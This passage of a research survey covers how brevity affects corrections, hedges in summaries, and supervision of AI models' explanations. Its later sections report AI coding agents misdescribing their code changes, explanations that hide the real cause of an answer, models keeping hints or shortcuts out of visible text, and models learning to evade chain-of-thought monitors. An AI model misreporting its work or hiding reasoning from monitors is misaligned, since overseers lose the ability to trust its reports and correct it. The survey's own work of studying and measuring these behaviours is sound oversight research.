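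*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that length penalties in GRPO tend to make training collapse, with outputs getting shorter and accuracy suddenly falling, often early on. One remedy it describes is to apply the penalty only to questions the model already answers correctly most of the time.

These results offer little evidence about corrections, because nearly all the tokens in question belong to the chain of thought. *DAPO* rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer is a whole number, which leaves no correction in the answer to lose. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck used mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions with fixed answers, and measured only accuracy and length, not how often the model said it was unsure.

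A penalty on the chain of thought might still affect corrections indirectly. Phare's second edition found that reasoning models were better at debunking claims put to them openly, but no better when a question presupposed the falsehood. A model that reasons less might therefore lose some of its advantage on openly stated claims. Separately, shorter reasoning may be harder for people to oversee.

Penalties on the length of the answer itself are more relevant, but researchers have tested them for other purposes. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model, with its chain of thought switched off, to write as human users do. There is no penalty when the reply is close in length to what the real person wrote, and the penalty is larger for replies that are too short than for those that are too long. A penalty like this would discourage the model from leaving out a correction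 if the reference answer contained one, since the omission could make the reply too short.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) trained models that interpret images to give shorter answers by choosing their training data, without a length penalty. It then checked whether the reduction came from a change in how often the models refused to answer, and found that at least 98 per cent of it came from shorter answers to questions they did answer. This check did not cover whether the shorter answers had dropped a warning or a correction.

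The closest evidence from training comes from Kenton and colleagues' debates, where refutations stayed useful under a length penalty. But the critic's whole task in those debates was to find fault. An assistant that corrects a user's premise does so unasked, and a grader may not reward the correction.

None of these training experiments counted how many corrections a model made before and after training with a length penalty. This would not be hard to test by giving the 300 false premises to L1-Max and to the same model trained without length control, with no instruction about length to either, and comparing how many each corrects.

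## What summaries do to corrections and qualifications

Keeping a correction when summarising a document is an easier task for a language model than correcting a user's false premise, because somebody has already found the error and written the correction. Yet models often drop the words that limit or contradict a claim, and lack of space is only part of the reason. In several recorded cases, keeping the qualification would have taken at most one more word.

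### Twenty words for a claim and its correction

Take the bridge with the recalled steel again. A newspaper quotes a resident's false claim, which is 12 words long: "The bridge is unsafe because its steel came from a recalled batch." The article then corrects it in 60 words:

> The steel did come from a batch that its maker recalled, but the recall concerned missing paperwork. Engineers later tested the steel for strength, hardness, cracking and weld quality, and it passed all four tests. A second laboratory repeated the tests in March with the same results. The council has inspected the bridge twice since it opened and found no faults.

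A summary has only 20 words for all this. If it shortened everything in proportion, the claim would get about three words and the correction about 17, which would suit the truth very well. A program that summarises by copying whole sentences can't do that. The claim uses 12 of the 20 words, and the shortest sentence in the correction has 11, so there is no room for both. A language model can rewrite the text instead, which gives it more options:

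| Summary | Words | What a reader would probably believe |
|---|---|---|
| "A resident says the bridge is unsafe because its steel came from a recalled batch." | 15 | The bridge may be dangerous, and nobody has answered the resident |
| "A resident's claim that the bridge is unsafe because of recalled steel is false." | 14 | The bridge is safe, if the reader trusts the source, and perhaps the maker never recalled the steel |
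| "The bridge's steel has passed all four safety tests." | 9 | The bridge is safe, but news of the recall may later come as a shock |
| Nothing about the steel | 0 | Whatever the reader believed before |
| "The bridge's steel came from a recalled batch but later passed all four safety tests, so the bridge is safe." | 20 | The bridge is safe, and the recall is no reason to doubt it |

The last summary fits, so writers can stay within the limit without misleading the reader. The nine-word headline "Bridge is safe: recalled steel passed all four tests" would also work, and it is three words shorter than the claim. Both versions leave out the second laboratory and the inspections, which a sceptical reader might want to know about.

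The bare denial is risky because the claim is a half-truth. The maker did recall the steel, but a reader who takes "false" to cover the whole claim will think it didn't. The denial also gives no reason, and in Ecker's experiments the effect of a correction lasted longer when it included a reason.

The summary that repeats only the claim contains no error, since a resident did say this. A model might produce it because the claim is one self-contained sentence and is probably why the newspaper ran the story. The correction takes four sentences, and each looks like a detail. If the model summarises several articles, all of them may repeat the claim while only one corrects it.

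### Findings that become too broad

Scientific papers contain many qualifications, such as who took part in a study and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one.

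| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model they tried it on except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds. They compare this to people being told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals under any of the three versions tested. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their wording is, to zero rather than 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

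Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, but their examples suggest that length was often not the problem. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" saves no words. Another study found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo did over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 shortened the conclusion from 43 words to 18 and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. But 18 words are also enough to state the result: "Dulaglutide was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes".

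Experts who summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, also had little space. Their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries were still more informative and faithful than those of language models.

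These rates probably exaggerate the harm. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening as an error, even if the evidence justified it, and a change of tense may mislead few readers. They also tested models that developers have since replaced. But *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) notes that broad statements without a quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", can lead people to overgeneralise, especially when audiences interpret them differently.

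### Hedges and negations

In a doctor's notes, "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 preserve such differences. They collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 hedged or negated statements, about a third of them negations such as "no evidence of".

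When Du and colleagues asked for a brief summary for the next doctor, the models mentioned 50 to 55 per cent of the conditions. Leaving some out is normal in a summary. But when the models mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty only 43 to 46 per cent of the time, and in 38 to 42 per cent of cases they removed the hedge or negation.

Dropping "possible" saves only one word, so brevity is a poor explanation. The models did even worse when asked to rewrite the notes in plain language for patients, with no request to be brief, keeping the original certainty 34 to 39 per cent of the time. They also seemed able to identify hedges. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly how certain a statement was, it chose the correct level from five options 78 per cent of the time.

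The figures are approximate, because a program picked out the statements and human reviewers judged its choices correct in 82 per cent of the cases they checked. Du and colleagues also report hedges and negations together, so their results do not show how often a model turned "no evidence of pneumonia" into "pneumonia". A more direct test of the effect of length would be to have the same model summarise the same notes in 50, 200 and 500 words.

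Losing some hedges may do no harm. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, not formal ones. A speaker's "I guess" may be a verbal habit, though it may also be the only sign that the speaker is unsure.

### Minority opinions

A summary of many opinions has little space for each. If 1 per cent of people hold a view and a 300-word summary allots space in proportion, that view gets three words. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that many systems favour the most frequent views, which can push aside less common but important ones. A correction is in the same position when one article disputes a claim that ten others repeat.

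*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scored how well summaries by 18 models represented each person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. People who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When a program picked out unusual opinions instead, the gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

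The gaps are consistent but small, and the scores came from a model that agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). The experiment varied how many opinions went into a summary but not how long the summary could be, so it doesn't show whether a longer summary would have been fairer or would have described the majority's view in more detail.

### Audits of news answers

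The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to check how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem.

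Most of these problems had little to do with length. Sourcing had serious problems in 31 per cent of answers, and accuracy in 20 per cent. Missing context, which is closer to Bastiat's complaint, was a significant problem in 14 per cent. Copilot's figure was 23 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

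That is plausible, but nobody tested it by asking Copilot for longer answers. Several broadcasters found Gemini concise too, and its answers lacked context no more often than those of the wordier ChatGPT and Perplexity. Copilot also used some of its few words badly. One answer about how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs omitted the calculation but mentioned that Brexit had helped the United Kingdom avoid some of them. Across all kinds of problem, Copilot did about as well as ChatGPT, with significant problems in 37 per cent of its answers compared with 36 per cent of ChatGPT's.

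One of ChatGPT's errors was to state that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11 per cent. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 per cent. ChatGPT could have included this qualification without adding a word, by replacing "219" with "29".

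A later test gives weak evidence that short summaries do worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). These summaries tend to be shorter than a chatbot's answer, but they may also rely on different models and sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

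Sometimes the correction never reaches the model. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82 to 88 per cent of cases, they answered that the paper had not been retracted. A model that summarises such a paper without checking online would probably leave out the retraction, however long the summary was.

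### How developers train and score summaries

Developers can train a summariser on documents paired with human-written summaries, and can also use people's ratings of its summaries as the reward. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters prefer confident, widely applicable statements and mark down hedged ones, which would train a model to drop qualifications, though they did not test this. A length penalty could make the effect stronger.

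A common way to score a summary is to count the words it shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "The scan showed no evidence of pneumonia". If a model drops the "no", its summary still matches six of the seven words but means the opposite.

Other measures compare meanings instead of exact words, but they can miss the same error. The clinical summaries in Du and colleagues' experiment scored between 82 and 86 per cent on one such measure, BERTScore. When the researchers told the models to preserve hedges, the share of statements with the right level of certainty rose by 12 to 19 points, but BERTScore rose by only about two.

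Factuality measures check whether the source supports each statement in the summary. They can catch "pneumonia" where the source has "possible pneumonia", but not a correction that the summary omits. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. The 15-word summary that repeats the resident's claim would pass, since the article does quote the resident.

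### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a more specific instruction. When Du and colleagues told the models not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones, the summaries kept the original certainty 56 to 63 per cent of the time, a clear improvement. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, the general request to avoid inaccuracies had backfired, so it may help to name the error. However, Du and colleagues' prompt also asked the models to keep the original level of detail, and the summaries mentioned more conditions than before, so some of the improvement may have come from writing more.

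Another approach is to reserve space for disagreement. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system that writes one summary of the opinions in favour, one of those against, and a third that merges them. This guarantees the objection a place, whereas a single summary can drop it. But this kind of summary has no established benchmark, and the researchers presented the system as a demonstration, not as evidence that it preserves objections better. In the bridge example, equal space would also give the resident's wrong claim too much room.

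Linking each sentence to its source lets readers check what a summary contains, but only if the links are right. The EBU found serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers. Some journalists in the audit also needed several hours to check a single answer, and few readers would spend that long. Even a correct link would only confirm that the resident said the bridge was unsafe, and would not show readers that the summary had left out the tests.

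Karkehabadi and colleagues address that gap by scoring omissions directly. They change one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and barely change if it doesn't. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, 24 of which differed in whether they included a qualification. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the best version of the method would pick out the omission 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best method that did not alter the source would do so 64 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50.

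Much of that advantage may come from wording, because the probability also changes when someone only rephrases the fact in the source. Adjusting for this lowered the results of a simpler version of the method from 71–78 per cent to 59–62 per cent.

A checklist is easier to apply. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary has dropped words like "may" or "suggests". But a person or model still has to answer them reliably, and in the study of public opinions, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings.

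Karkehabadi and colleagues' method also requires someone to say in advance which fact to look for. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, is designed to learn from past summaries which sentences a clinician would include, then check whether the new summary covers them. This could catch a missing test result that clinicians normally report. But if clinicians usually left out a certain kind of caveat, the system would learn to treat such caveats as unimportant.

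## Oversight from short model explanations

A supervisor who doubts a model's account of its own work can check the work, but the account is meant to save them that trouble. If the model has changed some files, the supervisor can inspect them to see what it did. Its reasons are harder to check, because a model can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

### Three words about 2,000 lines

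Suppose a company asks a model to tidy up the program that calculates its customers' bills. The model changes 2,000 lines of code and writes "No behaviour changed". Those three words are a claim about every bill the program could produce, and the model can write them whether or not it has checked. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need five hours to read the changes, and might still miss a mistake.

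Suppose the old program rounded half a penny up and the new one rounds it to the nearest even number, so a charge of 12.5 pence used to come out as 13 and now comes out as 12. That single case refutes the claim that the two programs give the same results, and anyone can confirm it in seconds by running both.

Finding the exception takes most of the effort. If the faulty rounding is on one line, reading 100 of the 2,000 lines at random finds it 5 per cent of the time. Comparing the old and new versions' output on random bills works better. If one bill in a thousand contains an exact half-penny, 1,000 bills have a 63 per cent chance of exposing the difference, and 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance. But if half-pennies appear in only one customer's contract, random bills may never include one.

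The model could have written other short accounts of the same work:

| What the model writes | Words | What the supervisor has to do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is now cleaner and easier to maintain" | 9 | Read the code and form an opinion |
| "No behaviour changed" | 3 | Find a bill that comes out differently |
| "All 412 existing tests still pass" | 6 | Run the tests |
| "I replaced the rounding function and did not test half-pennies" | 10 | Try one bill with half a penny in it |

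The statement about the tests is easy to check, but it may be true even though the program is now wrong, because the 412 tests may not include a half-penny. A model rewarded for approval could learn to make true, checkable statements about the parts of its work that went well. The ten-word account is more useful because it shows the supervisor where an error is likely. It is only seven words longer than "No behaviour changed", so few length limits would rule it out.

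With that account, the supervisor is like the judge who can settle a dispute over a million gates by reading 23 bits, except that the model that made the mistake, rather than an opponent, chooses where the supervisor looks. The model may not have detected the mistake, or may withhold it.

### Descriptions of real code changes

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared program in a pull request, which contains the changes and a description for the person who decides whether to accept them. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents on how well the description matched the code. They found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7 per cent.

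They also classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly wrong. About 45 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22 per cent left out significant changes. In refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, the most common problem was understating the changes (about 40 per cent), as in the billing program example.

The 1.7 per cent figure is rough. On a sample that people had also checked, the automatic scoring flagged only 55 per cent of the misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were acceptable. It also marks down descriptions that seem too brief for the amount of code changed, so "No behaviour changed" would lose marks even if it were true.

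Reviewers accepted 28 per cent of the badly described pull requests and 80 per cent of the others. The accepted ones took 56 hours on average if they were badly described, compared with 16 hours for the others. Those hours include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. Gong and colleagues think that unreliable descriptions undermine trust. That is plausible, but an agent that describes changes it never made has also failed to do the work, and a reviewer would reject that pull request however much they trusted the agent.

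Other comparisons are more favourable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits. Pham and Ghaleb's *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. The agents described individual steps slightly better than people did (0.72 against 0.68 on a measure of similarity) and summarised whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). But a high similarity score is weak evidence that a description is true, because "behaviour changed" and "no behaviour changed" share most of their words and would probably get similar scores.

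### Whether an explanation names the real reason

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the model's answer. One way to test this is to change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) did this with 75 models from 13 families in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into three sets of common-sense questions, 20,000 times per set.

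In one question, an older man was sweeping the ground while somebody entered "the building", and the model Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text did not give enough information to tell. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it became 94 per cent sure that the man was outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground. A supervisor would find that explanation reasonable and would not know that the word "greyish" had changed the answer.

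An earlier version of the test counted how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score on this version by copying the whole question into its explanation, which includes every influential word but doesn't help the reader tell which words those are. A later version measures the correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation. Siegel and colleagues prove that copying the question gets no credit on this measure, but also show that the measure tends to favour short explanations.

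On one set of questions, only 1.4 per cent of the insertions changed Qwen's answer. The table combines that percentage with invented figures for a model that gives either concise or comprehensive explanations after 1,000 insertions.

| | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Other inserted words mentioned | 20 of 986 | 296 of 986 |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0.35 | 0.14 |
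| Correlation if half of the inserted words were influential | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The concise explanations are more than twice as faithful when measured by the correlation, although they leave out half of the words that mattered. If influential words were common and the model mentioned them at the same rates, the two styles would score about the same. Siegel and colleagues found that Qwen's real explanations also tended to get higher correlations when they were concise.

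A supervisor might still prefer either style. Only 4 per cent of the words that the comprehensive explanations mention were influential, compared with 26 per cent for the concise ones, so the reader has much more to sift through. But the reader may need only a few seconds to dismiss an irrelevant word, and a concise explanation could omit an influential one, such as the applicant's nationality in a loan decision.

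Siegel and colleagues therefore asked for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and combined the results into one score, F-AUROC. The score is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if a model can mention every influential word and no others. The two styles in the table would together score 0.84. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones of the same family. Training models to follow instructions let the researchers control explanation length, but did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning influential words and leaving out the rest.

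*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reached a similar result by having models propose edits to a text that would change their own answers. Larger models' edits succeeded more often, and the improvement did not come mainly from longer explanations. In both experiments, using a more capable model seems to improve faithfulness more than raising the word limit does.

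That conclusion may not extend to the cases that worry supervisors most. In a common-sense question, the reason that sounds best is usually also the real one, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons people would object to. If developers used the tests as a reward, models might also tailor their explanations to the tests, for example by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs.

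### What longer reasoning reveals

A supervisor or a second model can also read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Researchers call a model monitorable if such a reader can tell what it is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers found both to be high in several leading models, none of which had been given a reason to evade the reader.

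*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that reasoning text should cover the key factors that shaped the answer, and that it cannot and should not reflect every detail of the computation. The scoring of monitors can penalise indiscriminate flagging. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad cases and clears 80 per cent of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

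The chain of thought often contains things that the shorter answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer 10,506 times. Of these responses, 55 per cent mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, 0.5 per cent only in the answer, 32 per cent in both and 12 per cent in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases.

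Lack of space probably doesn't explain why models leave hints out of their answers, because mentioning a hint takes one sentence. A shortage of words should also have affected different hints about equally. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it in both their reasoning and their answer 59 per cent of the time. When it was information they should not have had, they mentioned it only in their reasoning 63 per cent of the time. Young suspects that training is responsible, because if the reward depends only on the answer, a model may learn to keep anything suspicious out of it.

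The models also differed widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 20 per cent of cases. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93 per cent, and none of its 819 answers mentioned the hint. But Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, and some of these, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear by chance in several thousand tokens of reasoning. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

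Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries displayed for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. It also found that in 9 of 18 mathematics solutions, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that kept only the derivation would give a false idea of how the model reached the answer.

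Long reasoning also seems harder to fake. In research published in March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control what their reasoning showed, especially when they reasoned for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to a Chinese news report on those tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words.

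But models have less and less need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技 also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

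A length penalty on the chain of thought could speed this up. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because its chain of thought had been compressed. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output made all three more monitorable. Developers therefore seem able to undo at least part of the harm from compression, though one compressed model is little evidence of how much shortening is safe.

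Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes another kind of penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts. In a small training run, the penalty mistakenly took the model's written reasoning into account. The model then wrote less about shortcuts but did not take fewer, and it left a larger share of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

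Google's penalty gave the model a specific reason to leave admissions out, so it doesn't show what a length penalty would do. A length penalty penalizes an admission no more than any other sentence of the same length.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

Sceptics can reply that longer explanations give a model more room to persuade people without telling them anything useful. Young cites some support for this, including research in which models reached an answer early and then kept writing reasoning that did not affect it, and other research in which longer chains of thought were not necessarily more faithful. In the question about the man sweeping, an extra paragraph on brooms and pavements would have made the model's explanation more convincing but no more faithful.

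The danger is greater if the supervisor treats the model's reasoning as evidence of good behaviour. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong. A monitor that reads an innocent explanation for a suspicious action may dismiss the suspicion. Kenton and colleagues' AI judge had a similar weakness, a bias towards wordy critiques.

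These are good reasons not to reward length or be reassured by it, but weaker reasons for discarding the long text. Young's models mentioned the hint in their reasoning far more often than in their answers, so a supervisor who kept only the answers would have lost most of those mentions. A long record can be useful to someone searching it for a particular problem, even if it would impress and mislead someone who read it from beginning to end.

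### Records, critiques and questions

One design gives the supervisor a short explanation in which each statement links to a full record of the work. In the billing example, the model could write "I replaced the rounding function but haven't tested it on half-pennies" and link to the 16 relevant lines. At 400 lines an hour, the supervisor would need about two and a half minutes to read those lines, instead of five hours to read everything.

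The links don't help with anything the explanation omits. To discourage omissions, the supervisor could give each account a one-in-twenty chance of being checked against the whole record behind it. That would add an average of 15 minutes per account. If a full check always exposed an omission, a model that left something out every time would have a 64 per cent chance of being caught within twenty accounts. However, the record may also be incomplete, as it was in the 12 per cent of Young's cases where the hint appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

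Another design has a second model read the work and write critiques. This shifts the searching to a machine, which can go through all 2,000 lines or run both versions of the program on thousands of bills. The most useful critique would be a test case, such as "12.5 used to give 13 and now gives 12", because the supervisor can try it at once and loses only seconds if the critic is wrong. If the critic writes that the rounding "looks risky", the supervisor still has to read the code. Gong and colleagues recommend automatic checks of this sort for pull requests, to flag doubtful descriptions before a person reviews them.

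The closest evidence on how critiques affect a supervisor comes from debate experiments. In Michael and colleagues' debates, adding a second human expert made judges more accurate and reduced how much they had to read, but GPT-4 debaters did not improve accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the shortest critiques worked about as well as longer ones, but the judge was a model. Critiques might help more in code review, which neither experiment tested, because a critic can often supply a test that settles the dispute.

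When a critic finds nothing, the supervisor gets another short, sweeping claim, "no errors found", which has the same weakness as "no behaviour changed". If the critic ran 3,000 bills, its report should include that, so the supervisor can judge what the search would have missed. When an argument is obfuscated and neither model can locate the flaw, the critic's failure to find one is very little evidence that the argument is sound.

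Supervisors can also ask questions. "What does the new program charge for 12.5 pence?" has a short answer that anyone can check. If the model has just claimed that no behaviour changed, it must either contradict that claim or give an answer that one run of the program will refute. But a supervisor who thinks to ask about half-pennies has already done most of the search for the changed behaviour. A broader question, such as which inputs the model did not test, requires less knowledge but depends more on the model's honesty.

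The model can also change its explanation once the direction of the questions is clear. A supervisor could guard against this by questioning earlier copies of the model, as Barnes and colleagues did in debates. Several copies could each list the inputs on which the old and new programs might differ. If only one lists half-pennies, the supervisor can test that case.
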